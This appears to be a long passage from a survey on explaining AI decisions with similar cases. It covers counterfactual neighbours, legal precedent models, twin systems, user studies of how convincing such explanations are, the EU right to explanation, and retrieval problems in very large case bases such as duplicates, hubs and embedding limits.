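A nearest unlike neighbour explains little if it differs from the query in many ways. Keane and Smyth (2020), in *Good Counterfactuals and Where to Find Them*, give the example of an 80-kilogram man who drank six units of alcohol in an hour on an empty stomach and was over the limit. A useful comparison is a man who was under the limit and differed only in drinking the six units over an hour and a half. A woman who drank slightly more over three hours after a full meal was also under the limit, but she differs from the first man in four ways, so her case does not show which difference mattered.

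Keane and Smyth count an unlike neighbour as good if it differs from the query in at most two features. They base this limit on research into how people learn categories and say it needs more testing with users. They compared cases on opposite sides of a decision boundary in 20 datasets common in CBR research. In nearly every dataset, fewer than 1 per cent of the pairs met the limit.

The share of pairs that yield good counterfactuals may understate how often users can be given one, because each person needs only one. In the blood-alcohol data, 1.5 per cent of the pairs qualified, which is about 285,000 pairs among 9,291 cases. A later experiment measured the share of cases with at least one good counterfactual, which is more relevant. This share averaged about 11 per cent across five datasets, even when values within 1 or 2 per cent of each other counted as equal.

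To cover the other 89 per cent, Keane and Smyth reuse the good pairs as templates:

1. Find the stored pair in which one case is most similar to the query.
2. Copy the query, but replace the values of the features that differ within the pair with those of the pair's other case.
3. Ask the prediction model whether this new combination changes the outcome.
4. If it doesn't, try values from other cases with the desired outcome, nearest first, until one works or none are left.

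At the clinic, cases B and D differ only in their first reading, which was 7 for B, who went home, and 9 for D, whom staff admitted. Suppose the program with k = 1 sends home a patient at (7, 6). The nearest case is B, so the program could use B and D as a template and change the patient's first reading to 9. The nearest case to (9, 6) is D, so the program would admit such a patient, and the screen could show that a first reading of 9 would have changed the decision.

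Steps 1 to 3 raised the share of queries with a good counterfactual to just over 40 per cent, and step 4 raised it to just under 94 per cent. But nobody at the clinic had readings of (9, 6). Each value comes from a real person, which makes absurd values less likely, but the combination may never have occurred. The user therefore sees the model's prediction for an invented patient rather than a real patient's outcome.

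### Precedents that compel a decision

A fortiori cases play a stronger role in legal reasoning. HYPO and CATO, two influential systems for legal argument, represent a case as a set of relevant facts, called factors, that each favour one side. A lawyer cites an earlier case that had the desired outcome and shares favourable factors with the new one. The opponent can distinguish it by pointing out a favourable factor that the new case lacks, or an unfavourable one that only the new case has.

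John Horty's theory of precedential constraint describes what a court must decide to stay consistent with its earlier decisions. *Bridging Case-based Reasoning in Law and Reasoning about Classifiers* (Liu, Lorini and colleagues, 2022) illustrates it with disputes over trade secrets. In one precedent, the defendant had obtained a company's secret by deception, and the company had taken security measures. The company won, even though the information was available elsewhere and the company had disclosed the secret to outsiders. If a new dispute has the same facts, except that the company did not disclose the secret, the company must win again, because the defendant has one fewer fact in its favour and nothing else has changed. This one precedent determines the outcome, even if many less relevant cases were decided for the defendant.

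How far a precedent reaches depends on the reason behind it. In Horty's *result model*, the precedent establishes only that all the company's factors together outweighed all the defendant's. In his *reason model*, the judge can name deception alone as the deciding factor. Suppose that in a third dispute the defendant used deception and the information was available elsewhere, but the company took no security measures. Under the reason model the company must win, whereas under the result model the court is free to decide either way. A display that showed only the old facts and outcome would omit the judge's reason, which makes the difference here. Similarly, the clinic's records list what staff did but not why.

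Factors in these models are either present or absent, while the clinic's readings are numbers. The same test works if a higher reading always favours admission.

| Case | Action taken | Compared with the new patient at (5, 5) | What it compels |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (5, 4) | admitted | less ill | admit |
| B (7, 5) | sent home | sicker | send home |
| C (5, 8) | sent home | sicker | send home |
| D (9, 5) | admitted | sicker | nothing |
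| E (1, 2) | sent home | less ill | nothing |

Cases D and E count in the weighted vote of five but give no a fortiori reason for either action. For a patient at (4, 9), none of the five cases compels either action, but with k = 1 the program would send that patient home because C is the nearest case.

The cases conflict for the patient at (5, 5). B and C were at least as ill as A on both readings, yet A was admitted and they were sent home. Horty's constraint applies only to a consistent case base, so it can't settle this case until someone resolves the conflict. The program still produces a recommendation by voting, but an honest display must also show the cases against it: the two sicker patients sent home if it recommends admission, or the less ill patient admitted if it recommends sending the patient home.

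### An argument made of cases

Argumentation-based case reasoning can lay out disagreement between cases as a series of replies. *Technical Report on the Learning of Case Relevance in Case-Based Reasoning* (Paulino-Passos and Toni, 2023) studies a version in which the program starts from a default outcome. A stored case can attack the default, and a more specific case with the opposite outcome can attack that case. The query attacks any case that has a feature the query lacks, removing that case from the argument.

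Suppose a hospital's default is to send people home, and it has three earlier patients. Staff admitted F, who had a fever. They sent home G, who had a fever and a nurse at home. They admitted H, who had a fever, a nurse at home and low oxygen. A new patient has a fever and a nurse at home. The program's explanation would run as follows:

- The default is to send the patient home.
- F had a fever, and staff admitted F.
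- G also had a fever but had a nurse at home, and staff sent G home.
- H had both and staff admitted H, but H had low oxygen and the new patient doesn't.

H drops out, G counters F, and the default stands. An arbitrated dispute tree shows such a debate extended until one side has no reply. Unlike a list of nearest neighbours, it includes the strongest opposing cases and shows why they lost. It does not depend on distances or on how many patients resemble F. However, the hospital must choose a default, and if no relevant case attacks it, the default determines the outcome without any precedent.

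Paulino-Passos and Toni applied the method to 6,172 records from COMPAS, a system that US courts use to predict reoffending. They took yes-or-no features, such as being 21 or younger, from a decision tree. When they left out race and a redundant age category, the case-based method was 66.3 per cent accurate and an ordinary decision tree 67.5 per cent. The case-based model had on average 91 per cent fewer nodes, which might make it easier to read, but the researchers did not measure whether people understood it.

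Turning ages and counts into yes-or-no features makes many people look identical. When such people had different outcomes, the most accurate strategy was to merge them into one case with the majority outcome. A case in the dispute tree may therefore stand for a group, including people with the opposite outcome who do not appear in the tree.

### Twin systems

In a twin system, the cases only explain what a neural network has decided, whereas in the methods so far the case base usually has at least some part in the decision. Keane and Kenny (2019), in *How Case-Based Reasoning Explains Neural Networks*, also require that the network and the case retriever use the same data but run separately, and that the retriever takes its feature weights from the network. They checked 1,102 search results and found 34 papers that fit this definition, which described 21 systems. The earliest dated from 1999.

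The feature weights are meant to make the retriever's measure of similarity match the network's. One early method sets a feature to zero in every training case and measures how much the network's predictions change on average. This gives each feature the same weight for every query, although its effect may vary between queries. For example, an extra half hour after a drink can raise blood alcohol at first and lower it later. Nugent and Cunningham calculate new weights for each query. Their program changes the query's features one at a time, runs the network on each altered copy, and uses the results to fit a linear model, fitted most closely to the copies nearest the query. It then uses the size of each coefficient as that feature's weight when it searches for a real case.

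Suppose a network at the clinic admits everyone with a first reading of at least 5 and ignores the second. For the patient at (5, 5), a retriever that uses ordinary distance shows A, who is close on both readings, so a doctor would reasonably think both mattered. A retriever with perfect weights also ignores the second reading, so A and C are both at distance 0. Its explanation describes the network better but looks much less convincing, because staff admitted A and sent C home.

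The network itself would admit someone with C's readings. Poché, Hervier and Bakkay (2023), in *Natural Example-Based Explainability*, warn that a similar example confuses users if the model makes a different prediction for it. A twin display should therefore show both the network's prediction and the recorded action for each case.

Even perfect weights would not show that A caused the decision. If the clinic deleted A from the retriever, the explanation would change but the network would still admit the patient. A may have influenced the network during training, but so may cases that look nothing like the query. Poché and colleagues treat finding influential training examples as a separate problem. *Justifications Derived from Inconsistent Case Bases* uses "justifications" only for explanations produced without access to the model, because such explanations do not describe exactly how the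 model reached its decision.

Nugent and Cunningham argue that case-based explanations avoid the usual trade-off between readability and accuracy about the model, since a case stays simple however complicated the model is. The case does stay readable, but the similarity measure still has to capture how the model behaves. Poché and colleagues doubt that existing measures do this reliably and find no agreement in the literature on which is best. A developer can check how often the retrieved cases would lead to the same prediction as the network's, but even perfect agreement would not prove that the retrieval and the network rely on the same features.

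### Other people's records and the duty to explain

All these displays, except those with invented examples, show one person's record to another. A doctor may already have access to the record, but a patient who asks for an explanation usually has no right to read another patient's record. Removing the name may not be enough, because a relative or colleague could recognise someone from a rare combination of age, illness and date. The hospital could show ranges instead of exact values or leave features out, but this makes it harder for the patient to check whether the cases are alike. An invented example protects privacy better but isn't evidence of what happened to a real patient.

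European law gives people some right to an explanation when a decision about them is automated. In February 2025, the EU Court of Justice ruled in case C-203/22, in which a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract after an automated credit check. The court held that such a person can demand an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually used to process their data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed list of every step is enough. The court suggested that it might be enough to explain how far the result would have changed if the personal data had been different.

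On that reasoning, showing case A alone would probably fall short, because it explains neither the distance measure nor the vote. The clinic could instead state that its program with k = 1 would have sent the patient home at readings just beyond (5.6, 5.3). That seems closer to what the court had in mind, and it reveals nobody else's record. A twin system would have more difficulty, because the person is entitled to know the procedure actually applied, and the retriever was not part of it. The ruling may not cover a program that only advises the doctor who makes the decision.

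The court also considered explanations that contain trade secrets or other people's protected data. The company cannot refuse on those grounds alone. It must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see.

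## What people learn from the cases they are shown

An explanation is intelligible only if the people who receive it can follow it, and the surest way to find out is to test them. Researchers who show cases to people have measured three different things:

- *Convincingness.* People rate how persuasive an explanation is, usually from 1 to 5. Ratings of trust and usefulness are similar, since they also record opinions.
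- *Prediction.* People say what the system will do with a new query, and the researcher checks their answers. This tests understandability directly.
- *Error detection.* People accept or reject the system's answers, and the researcher checks whether they reject the wrong ones.

People can find the cases they are shown convincing and still be unable to predict what the system will do or catch its mistakes. At the clinic, with k = 1, a doctor who found case A convincing would wrongly expect the program to admit the patient at (6, 5), and she might not notice a typing error in A's record.

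### Cases compared with rules

Gates and Leake trace the first human study of cases as explanations to 2003, when Cunningham, Doyle and Loughrey showed 37 people predictions of whether a drinker was over the legal limit for driving. Each prediction came with a similar case, a rule or no explanation, and participants rated how convincing it was. Cases scored significantly better than rules.

The participants' ratings of convincingness support Leake's view that real precedents persuade people, but they do not measure whether the participants learned more from the cases. A rule about drinks and hours might be less persuasive than a real person's record but more useful for predicting what the system will do next, because it applies to many drinkers.

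### Doctors judging similar patients

In *An Evaluation of the Usefulness of Explanation in a CBR System*, Doyle and Cunningham (2006) evaluated case-based explanation in a program that advised on patients with bronchiolitis, a lung infection that mostly affects infants. The program showed an earlier patient's case, a text about the features that mattered in the comparison, and an estimate of its own confidence. Doyle and Cunningham concluded that this kind of explanation made the system more useful to practitioners. Because the program presented all three together, the result does not establish how much the earlier case contributed.

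According to Gates and Leake, 106 domain experts judged how confident they were in the system and whether the case was appropriate. Another 14 judged whether the nearest case or a selected one explained the decision better. The selected cases were meant to support the decision more strongly, like the a fortiori cases in the previous section. They were judged better for bronchiolitis, but not for blood-alcohol predictions or a third task called e-clinic. Doyle's team suspected that it is harder to see which way each feature pushes the decision in bronchiolitis, so a well-chosen case helps more there. If so, the best case to show depends on what the reader can already work out.

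What people learn from a case may also depend on their job. In *Comparison of the Evaluations of a Case-Based Reasoning Decision Support Tool*, Walsh, Doyle and colleagues compared ratings of a bronchiolitis program's output by the emergency doctors who had originally seen the patients with ratings by two paediatric emergency doctors with an interest in the disease. They expected kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 when raters agree perfectly, to be above 0.6. Agreement was only moderate on the program's recommendation, and fair or poor on the value of the earlier patient shown as an explanation.

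Developers often ask one or two experts to review a prototype, and this result suggests that such a review does little to predict how other doctors will judge the cases. The emergency doctors had also met the patients, so they may have known things not in the program's output. The study does not establish which group judged better.

Other medical and pharmaceutical tests were much smaller. Lamy and colleagues asked 11 people to choose breast cancer treatments using a visual display of the similarities between patients, and reported a very positive response. Massie, Craw and Wiratunga had two experts test a similar idea for designing tablets.

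### Four displays of the same prediction

The most detailed comparison of displays returned to blood alcohol. Gates, Leake and Wilkerson (2023), in *Cases are King*, recruited 110 people and analysed the answers of the 89 who completed all 12 trials correctly. Each trial described someone's visit to a bar. The system compared that person with 85 records of people leaving a pub, using gender, body frame, amount of alcohol, meal and length of visit, all with equal weight. It then predicted whether the person was over the limit and gave one of four explanations:

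- the nearest case and its outcome
- the nearest case with a short table of similarities and differences
- the nearest case with the same comparison written out as text
- the nearest case over the limit beside the nearest case under it, so that one of the two was the nearest unlike neighbour

Every participant saw each type three times. The researchers chose the 12 trials so that about half the predictions were wrong, and did not tell participants which. After each trial, participants rated from 1 to 5 whether the explanation gave good information for assessing the system's decision, whether it was convincing, and whether they would expect to trust the system's future decisions.

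The display with two opposing cases got the lowest ratings, although Gates and colleagues had expected the extra information to raise them. The table shows how many points higher the other displays scored, after the researchers corrected for wrong predictions and for how similar the nearest case was. Each figure is the midpoint of its confidence interval.

| Display | Good information | Convincing | Trust |
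|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest case alone | +0.25 | +0.30 | +0.26 |
| With a similarity table | +0.38 | +0.36 | +0.30 |
| With similarity in text | +0.37 | +0.26 | +0.26 |

All nine differences are statistically significant, up from seven before the correction, but they are small on a five-point scale. Tastes also varied among the 26 people who used the ordinary version of the system. On average, 54 per cent of them rated the similarity table higher for good information than the opposing pair, 23 per cent rated it lower, and the rest rated the two equally.

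According to the paper's summary, information about similarity had "some benefit", but the evidence is weak. Both displays that explained the similarity scored better than the opposing pair, but neither scored significantly better than the nearest case alone.

The lower ratings for the opposing pair do not show that it was a worse explanation. Someone who sees one similar drinker over the limit and another under it has good reason to be less convinced. About half of the system's predictions were wrong, so doubt was the right response, and a display that creates it might help people avoid mistakes. Even with that error rate, all four displays received positive average ratings.

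Wrong predictions had a statistically significant effect on all three ratings. Gates and colleagues think the ratings fell when the prediction was wrong or the nearest case was dissimilar, but they say they are not certain of the direction. They did not ask people to judge whether each prediction was right, which would have shown whether the opposing pair helped. It might have, since people in Doyle's evaluation found an opposing case useful when they considered the recommendation incorrect, although showing one made little difference overall.

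### When the similarity measure is hidden

Gates and colleagues also tested whether people value seeing how the system found its case. The 26 people in the ordinary group filled in a form with all the features at once. The other 63 used a conversational version, which asked one question at a time to narrow down the stored cases. A decision tree set the order of the questions for 30 of them. The remaining 33 first answered questions about the two most predictive features, the amount of alcohol and the meal.

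The researchers expected the conversations to raise ratings by making retrieval more transparent, but they found no significant difference between the groups. They conclude that the case itself matters most, and they find this encouraging for systems that learn their similarity measure with a neural network, because "an opaque similarity process may not decrease user perceptions" that the decision is well explained.

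The experiment supports this only weakly. A modest effect can easily go undetected in groups of 26 to 33 people. The conversation also revealed the order of the questions, but not how the program calculated similarity. Above all, no group used an opaque measure of similarity. The features were familiar and equally weighted, and people can judge from ordinary experience of pubs whether two drinkers are alike. Gates and colleagues still expect explanations of similarity to help in complex domains.

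Nugent and Cunningham explain that familiarity matters because a similarity measure can contain a good deal of domain knowledge, and showing only the case relies on the user having the same knowledge. A physiotherapist may share some of the knowledge built into SupportPrim PT, but a patient would have to take its matches on trust.

If the remark is nevertheless true, and people are just as satisfied when the similarity measure is hidden, developers have reason to be wary of satisfaction ratings. The bird classifiers that relied on traces of compression, for example, still displayed ordinary-looking pairs of birds. If users rate such a display as highly as a sound one, developers cannot detect the fault from the ratings. A hospital that chose its software by asking doctors to rate its explanations could end up with a sound system or a faulty one.

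### Predicting what the system will do

Microsoft's *Example-based explanations*, a page of advice for designers, claims that examples let users understand a system's reasoning quickly and then predict its behaviour. It also warns that the criteria for similarity may mean nothing to users. The evidence that examples help users understand and predict a system is less encouraging than the page suggests.

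Gates and colleagues describe a blood-alcohol study by Warren, Byrne and Keane (2023) that compared counterfactual explanations with causal ones, which name the factor responsible for the result. Counterfactual explanations improved people's knowledge of how the system worked slightly more, as measured by the accuracy of their predictions. The study also raised the concern that people overestimate their own understanding of causes, which is a reason to test their predictions rather than just ask how well they understand.

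*Evaluating XAI* compared rules with examples of past situations in which the system's advice had proved right or wrong. According to a reader's notes on the paper, people who saw rules were better at identifying the factor that decided the advice, but neither rules nor examples taught people to predict what the system would advise. This contrasts with the 2003 finding that cases were more convincing than rules, though the two studies used different explanations and tasks.

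How researchers test prediction also matters. If a doctor is shown case A and asked what the program did with the patient at (5, 5), she can read the answer off the screen. A stricter test would show her a series of decisions with their cases, then ask her, without explanations, what the program will do with new patients. To pass, she would have to learn something about where the program's decisions change. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment by Fel and colleagues with this design, but it concerned heatmaps, which highlight the parts of an image that influenced a network.

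### Mistakes that look more reasonable

Handwritten digits are convenient for studying errors because almost everyone can see when a computer has misread one. In *Explaining black-box classifiers using post-hoc explanations-by-example*, Kenny, Ford and colleagues (2021) used a twin system to explain a neural network's reading of each digit by showing similar training images. Over three studies, people judged right and wrong classifications with or without these examples, at error rates from 3 to 60 per cent. Gates and colleagues give the number of participants as 184.

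The examples' only effect was that people who saw them rated wrong classifications as less incorrect, though they still recognised them as errors. Ratings of right classifications did not change, so the gap between the two sets of ratings narrowed. The examples did not increase trust in the system, and trust fell once the error rate reached 3 per cent. *Play MNIST For Me!* (2020) reports the same effect on errors in two experiments with 349 people, and a loss of trust when the error rate was above 4 per cent. The two papers probably share some participants, so they should not count as independent confirmation.

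Trust fell at a 3 per cent error rate in this study, yet people in the blood-alcohol study rated a system positively even though it was wrong half the time. The most likely reason is that anyone can see that a 6 is not a 0, but nobody can tell from a description whether a drinker would fail a breath test. If so, people's trust depended more on how visible the system's errors were than on its accuracy.

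Rating an error as less incorrect can be sensible. In an example from Keane and Kenny, a network reads a handwritten 6 as a 0. The retriever shows training images that look like 6s but carry the label 0. A person who sees them understands how the network went wrong, and an engineer could check the labels. But this works because the person already knows the digit is a 6. Someone who did not know might take the same images as evidence that it was a 0.

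Ford and Keane (2022), in *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts*, showed 96 native English speakers in the United States, Britain and Ireland ordinary digits and digits in Kannada, a script used in the Indian state of Karnataka. For each script, participants judged 21 classifications, 9 of which were wrong. Each classification came with three similar training images. Before starting on a script, participants saw a typical image of each digit with its name, so they could compare shapes even if they had never seen the symbols.

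With the Kannada digits, people found it harder to tell right classifications from wrong ones, and they took longer. They also rated the helpfulness of the examples differently. Three similar images did not make up for a lack of knowledge, but everyone received examples in both scripts, so the experiment does not show whether the examples helped or misled them. A patient who looks at scans from similar patients may also lack the knowledge to interpret them, much like an English speaker looking at Kannada.

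### Prototype explanations put to the test

Kim and colleagues used HIVE, a set of tests for visual explanations, in 19 studies with 50 people each, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk. They tested two prototype networks, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, and two heatmap methods, GradCAM and BagNet. ProtoTree arranges its prototypes in a decision tree and checks at each branch whether the photograph contains the patch shown there.

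In the agreement task, participants saw a bird photograph and the explanation for one prediction, without the name of the species. They said whether they thought the prediction was right and how confident they were. The last column of the table gives the difference between the share of right predictions they accepted and the share of wrong predictions they accepted.

| Method | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong | Difference in points |
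|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 19.6 |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 3.2 |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 18.0 |
| GradCAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 5.2 |

A perfect explanation would score 100 in the last column, and one that gave people no information about whether a prediction was correct would score 0. ProtoPNet scored highest, but only slightly above BagNet, and people still believed more than half of its wrong predictions. ProtoTree's explanations made wrong predictions look almost as good as right ones.

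Kim and colleagues then used a distinction task, which made it harder for people simply to agree with the computer. Participants saw four predictions for the same photograph, each with its explanation, and chose the one they thought was right. Guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time. On photographs that the networks had classified correctly, people chose the right prediction 54.5 per cent of the time with ProtoPNet, 33.8 per cent with ProtoTree and 71.2 per cent with GradCAM. When GradCAM's network was wrong, people chose correctly only 26.4 per cent of the time. The researchers did not run the task on photographs that the prototype networks had misclassified, or test whether people could tell which species those networks had predicted, so the results for those networks cover error detection but not prediction.

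Participants also rated how similar the matched patches looked. Their ratings had almost no correlation with ProtoTree's scores (0.06) and no significant relationship with ProtoPNet's. Hoffmann's team exposed the same mismatch between human and network similarity by altering photographs, but here it appears with ordinary ones.

The prototype networks were at some disadvantage. Their full explanations overwhelmed people in pilot tests, so Kim and colleagues left out ProtoPNet's scores and weights, and had participants make only the last two decisions in a tree with 511 decision nodes. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* objects that hiding the scores and sorting the prototypes by species is the opposite of how many of these networks work. It also describes fine-grained ratings of vague ideas such as similarity as unreliable.

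The objection about ratings weakens the similarity result, but not the distinction task, where people chose one of four answers. The objection about missing scores is more serious, because participants with the scores could have repeated ProtoPNet's arithmetic and learned which species the network ranked highest, though not whether it was right. And if developers have to remove half of an explanation before people can use it, the complete version is not very understandable, even if it is faithful.

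### Relying on the system too much

Overreliance means accepting a system's answer when one should have rejected it. The agreement figures give a rough estimate of how much ProtoPNet's explanations would help. Suppose the network is right about 80 of 100 photographs, and a user accepts and rejects its answers at the rates in the table. The user would accept about 69 answers, of which 85 per cent would be right, slightly better than the 80 per cent they would get by accepting everything. About 21 of the 31 answers they rejected would also have been right, so rejecting those 31 would help only if the user had a better way to identify the bird.

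People still valued the explanations. Kim and colleagues asked how much more accurate a system without explanations would have to be before participants preferred it. The average answer was 6.2 per cent for low-risk uses such as identifying birds, and 10.9 per cent for high-risk uses such as driving. Participants were willing to give up more accuracy where mistakes were more serious, even though the explanations had not helped them much. Several said they had scored lower on the tasks than they expected, and participants' ratings of their own understanding fell slightly after they saw their scores.

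*Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022) describes a questionnaire about different kinds of explanation. Its questions fell into groups that the researchers interpreted as transparency, usability and whether a person could simulate the system. Scores correlated with both performance and trust, so a questionnaire like this may help a developer choose between designs. But a doctor cannot use a correlation across many people to determine whether a particular convincing explanation accompanies a right or wrong answer. The questionnaire also covered more than whether an explanation is convincing.

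Even a doctor who judges the cases well has to combine them with what she already knows. Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2022) point out that explanations do not show people how to weigh a system's prediction against their own. If the doctor knows that the new patient lives alone, for example, she cannot learn from cases A and B how much that should count.

Ford and Keane describe an experiment in which people made investments with the help of an assistant that was sometimes wrong. Some of them also received information about why each factor matters. Those people took fewer risks, sometimes went against the assistant's advice, and trusted it less. The added information would look like a failure if judged only by trust ratings, even though it led to more cautious decisions.

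### Who took part, and in what

Human tests of these explanations are rare. Only five of the sixteen projects in Gates and Leake's 2021 survey included one. Two used the blood-alcohol data, and the others dealt with tablet design, bronchiolitis and breast cancer. Keane and Kenny found fewer than five adequate user tests in the work on twin systems up to 2019, and called this an "embarrassment". Kim and colleagues describe their experiments as the first human studies of the prototype networks they tested.

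The participants were also a narrow group. In the study of four displays, about half were born between 1994 and 2003, and 90 per cent had a background in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, so they might be unusually comfortable comparing feature values. The HIVE participants knew little about machine learning, and the researchers deliberately chose a task that is hard for people who are not bird experts. An ornithologist would probably catch more of ProtoPNet's errors, but might do so from the photograph alone.

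The tasks left out much of what case-based systems do. In most of them, people judged a simple label, such as over or under the limit, or the species of a bird. None of the five projects in the 2021 survey involved a system that adapts its cases, so they cannot show whether a doctor could follow the clinic's steps from patient A's two-day stay to a recommendation of six days.

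## Very large case bases

Several of the case bases described so far hold only about a hundred records. A hospital archive may hold millions, and an agent that stores every attempt adds a case with each task. A larger case base is more likely to contain a case close to the query, but a short list of cases then explains less of the decision.

### Near-duplicates

Large collections contain many near-duplicates, records that are identical or almost identical to others. A clerk may enter the same patient's record twice, or an agent may do the same job every morning and store nearly the same record each time.

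Suppose somebody at the clinic saves patient B's record a second time. With k = 3, the program now uses A and both copies of B, and case C drops out. The weighted vote, which had favoured admission by 1.000 to 0.833, is now tied at 1 against 1/2 + 1/2, so the tie-breaking rule decides. With k = 5, the program sends the patient home by 1.333 to 1.250. A doctor who sees only the nearest case sees A every time and cannot tell that a duplicate affected the result.

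Whether the second record should count depends on where it came from. Two patients with readings of (7, 5), both sent home, are better evidence than one, but one patient's record saved twice is not. The vote treats both situations alike, so the hospital needs something like a patient number to tell them apart.

Duplicates also take up space on the screen, since an agent that retrieves four episodes may receive four runs of the same job. Stocker (2026) notes in *Towards Persistent Case-Based Memory for Autonomous Data Science* that Memento keeps every case, and describes an agent that filters cases for quality and uses embeddings to find duplicates. His tests compared this agent with a version that retrieved no cases, so they don't show how much the filtering helped. Merging records is also risky, because two patients with nearly identical embeddings may differ in a crucial fact.

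### Many cases at almost the same distance

In a very large case base, many different patients can be almost equally close to the query. Suppose a program decides whether to admit a patient by taking a weighted vote of the 100 nearest cases. All 100 lie at distances between 1.00 and 1.05 from the query, and staff admitted 52 of those patients. The program admits the new patient, but the nearest case contributes only about 1 per cent of the vote.

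Staff admitted 52 of the 100 nearest patients and sent the rest home. If the screen shows only the nearest three, and the order of the 100 is unrelated to the action taken, there is a 47 per cent chance that staff sent at least two of the three home. There is a 24 per cent chance that staff took the same action for all three, which would make an almost even split look unanimous. The cases shown did contribute to the decision, but the doctor would learn more from a line giving the count for all 100.

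Adding features can produce near-ties across the whole case base. *Distance concentration* is the tendency of the nearest and farthest cases to become almost equally distant as the number of features grows. Lakshman, Munyampirwa and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality*, restate the standard definition, in which D_max and D_min are the distances from the query to the farthest and nearest cases:

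D_max / D_min → 1 as the number of features goes to infinity

Distances concentrate if their relative variance, Var(d) / E(d)² (their variance divided by the square of their average), falls to zero as features are added. If it does not fall to zero and the case base is large enough, the distances do not concentrate.

Suppose a million patients have readings that vary independently, each following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. With two readings per patient, the farthest patient is more than a thousand times as far from a typical query as the nearest. With 1,000 readings, the nearest is about 40.5 away and the farthest about 49. The clinic's weights would then give the most similar patient only about 20 per cent more influence than the least similar one.

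*High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (2026) reports the same pattern for four kinds of standardised data and calls it an intrinsic property of high-dimensional geometry. That claim is too strong for real records, whose features are rarely independent. For example, a patient's weight and waist measurement tend to rise together, so the second adds little new variation. Lakshman and colleagues point out that search over embeddings works well enough for companies to use it widely, despite the many dimensions.

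They also prove that a developer can prevent concentration by adding a large enough penalty to the distance of every case that fails some condition, such as having the same diagnosis as the query. But the penalty only guarantees a gap between the nearest and farthest cases. Patients with the right diagnosis may still be at nearly the same distance from the query.

### Hubs

A *hub* is a case that appears among the nearest neighbours of very many queries. Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović (2010), in *Hubs in Space*, measure this with N_k(x), the number of other cases that have case x among their k nearest neighbours. The average of N_k is always k, so if a few cases appear very often, others must appear rarely. The skewness of the counts shows how uneven they are:

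S = E[(N_k − μ)³] / σ³

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the counts. Skewness is zero if the counts are spread evenly on both sides of the mean, and positive if a few cases have very high counts. Radovanović and colleagues calculated the skewness for 10,000 random points, with k = 5 and Euclidean distance.

| Number of features | Skewness, uniform data | Skewness, bell-curve data |
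|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.121 | 0.118 |
| 20 | 1.541 | 2.055 |
| 100 | 5.445 | 19.210 |

They also found positive skewness in most of the 50 real datasets they examined. Datasets with more features tended to have stronger hubs (rank correlation 0.62), but the effect was weaker than in random data.

Hubs and distance concentration are related but distinct. Cases near the centre of the data tend to be slightly closer to all other cases, and when all distances are similar, that small difference is enough to put a case on many nearest-neighbour lists.

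*HypRAG* (2026) gives an extreme example from text retrieval. The test ran 6,980 queries against 100,000 passages and returned ten results for each query. With one common embedding method, 97.45 per cent of the passages never appeared in any result. At least 30.2 per cent had to be absent, because there were only 69,800 results in total, but all of those results came from about 2,550 passages, which appeared an average of 27 times each. Another embedding method spread the results much more evenly, so developers have some control over the problem.

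A doctor cannot recognise a hub from seeing it once. The program may have retrieved a past patient mainly because their record is close to the average of all the records, which is a poor reason to treat the new patient in the same way. The hospital could count how often each case appears and show the number beside it. These counts would also reveal the *antihubs*, which appear on few or no lists. If most of five million records never influence a decision, it is misleading to tell a patient that the program draws on the experience of five million people.

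### Searches that miss the nearest case

Developers of large systems often replace an exhaustive search with an approximate one. Many popular methods link each case to some similar ones, forming a graph. A search starts at one case, follows links to cases closer to the query and keeps a list of the closest it has found. It stops when the links lead to nothing closer, so it may miss the nearest case.

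HNSW, a widely used method of this kind from 2016, adds sparser layers of links for making long jumps. In *Down with the Hierarchy*, Munyampirwa, Lakshman and Coleman (2024) compared it with a single-layer graph on 13 collections of 1 million to 100 million embeddings. The single layer performed just as well and needed less memory. They suggest that hubs, which make neighbours less informative, also make them faster to find because they already link distant parts of the graph. Memory use is still high, since building an HNSW graph for a billion embeddings takes more than 1.5 terabytes.

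*Recall* is the share of the true k nearest cases that a search returns. It has no typical value, because developers can usually raise it by keeping a longer list of candidates, which slows the search. If a search has a 95 per cent chance of finding each of the ten nearest cases, and misses are independent, it will find all ten only about 60 per cent of the time.

If such a search missed case A at the clinic, the program with k = 1 would send the new patient home and show B. The display would correctly show the case that determined the decision, but the caption "most similar patient" would be false, and the doctor could not tell this from the screen. For a disputed decision, the hospital can run an exhaustive search and compare the results. With five million embeddings of 1,000 numbers each, this takes roughly five billion multiplications, which a modern computer can do in seconds.

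### Combinations that no query can retrieve

Even an exhaustive search cannot retrieve every combination of cases from an embedding of a given size. Suppose three patients have a single reading each, of 4, 5 and 9. The two nearest to a query can be the patients at 4 and 5, or those at 5 and 9, but never those at 4 and 9, because the patient at 5 is always closer than one of them. A second reading could place the three patients at the corners of a triangle, which would make every pair retrievable.

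Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, derive a minimum size for the general problem. They represent n documents and all queries as embeddings of length 1 with d numbers each, and score a match by multiplying the corresponding numbers and adding the results. They require that for every set of k documents, some query scores each of them at least 2γ higher than any other document. This is possible only if:

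d ≥ log B(n, k) / log(1 + 1/γ)

B(n, k) is the number of different sets of k documents. The proof runs as follows:

1. Each set needs its own query, and the queries for any two sets must be at least 2γ apart.
2. Balls of radius γ around these queries therefore do not overlap.
3. All the balls fit inside one larger ball of radius 1 + γ.
4. The larger ball has (1 + 1/γ)^d times the volume of a small one, so there cannot be more sets than that.

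With a million documents and γ = 0.1, an embedding needs at least 52 numbers to make every set of 10 documents retrievable, 425 for every set of 100, and 3,296 for every set of 1,000. Memento gave its planner four cases, and for every set of four from a million, the formula's minimum is 22, far below the usual size of embeddings. Real systems probably need much more than these minimums. When Weller and colleagues adjusted the embeddings directly to make every pair retrievable, 100 documents took more than 18 numbers, although the formula's minimum is 4.

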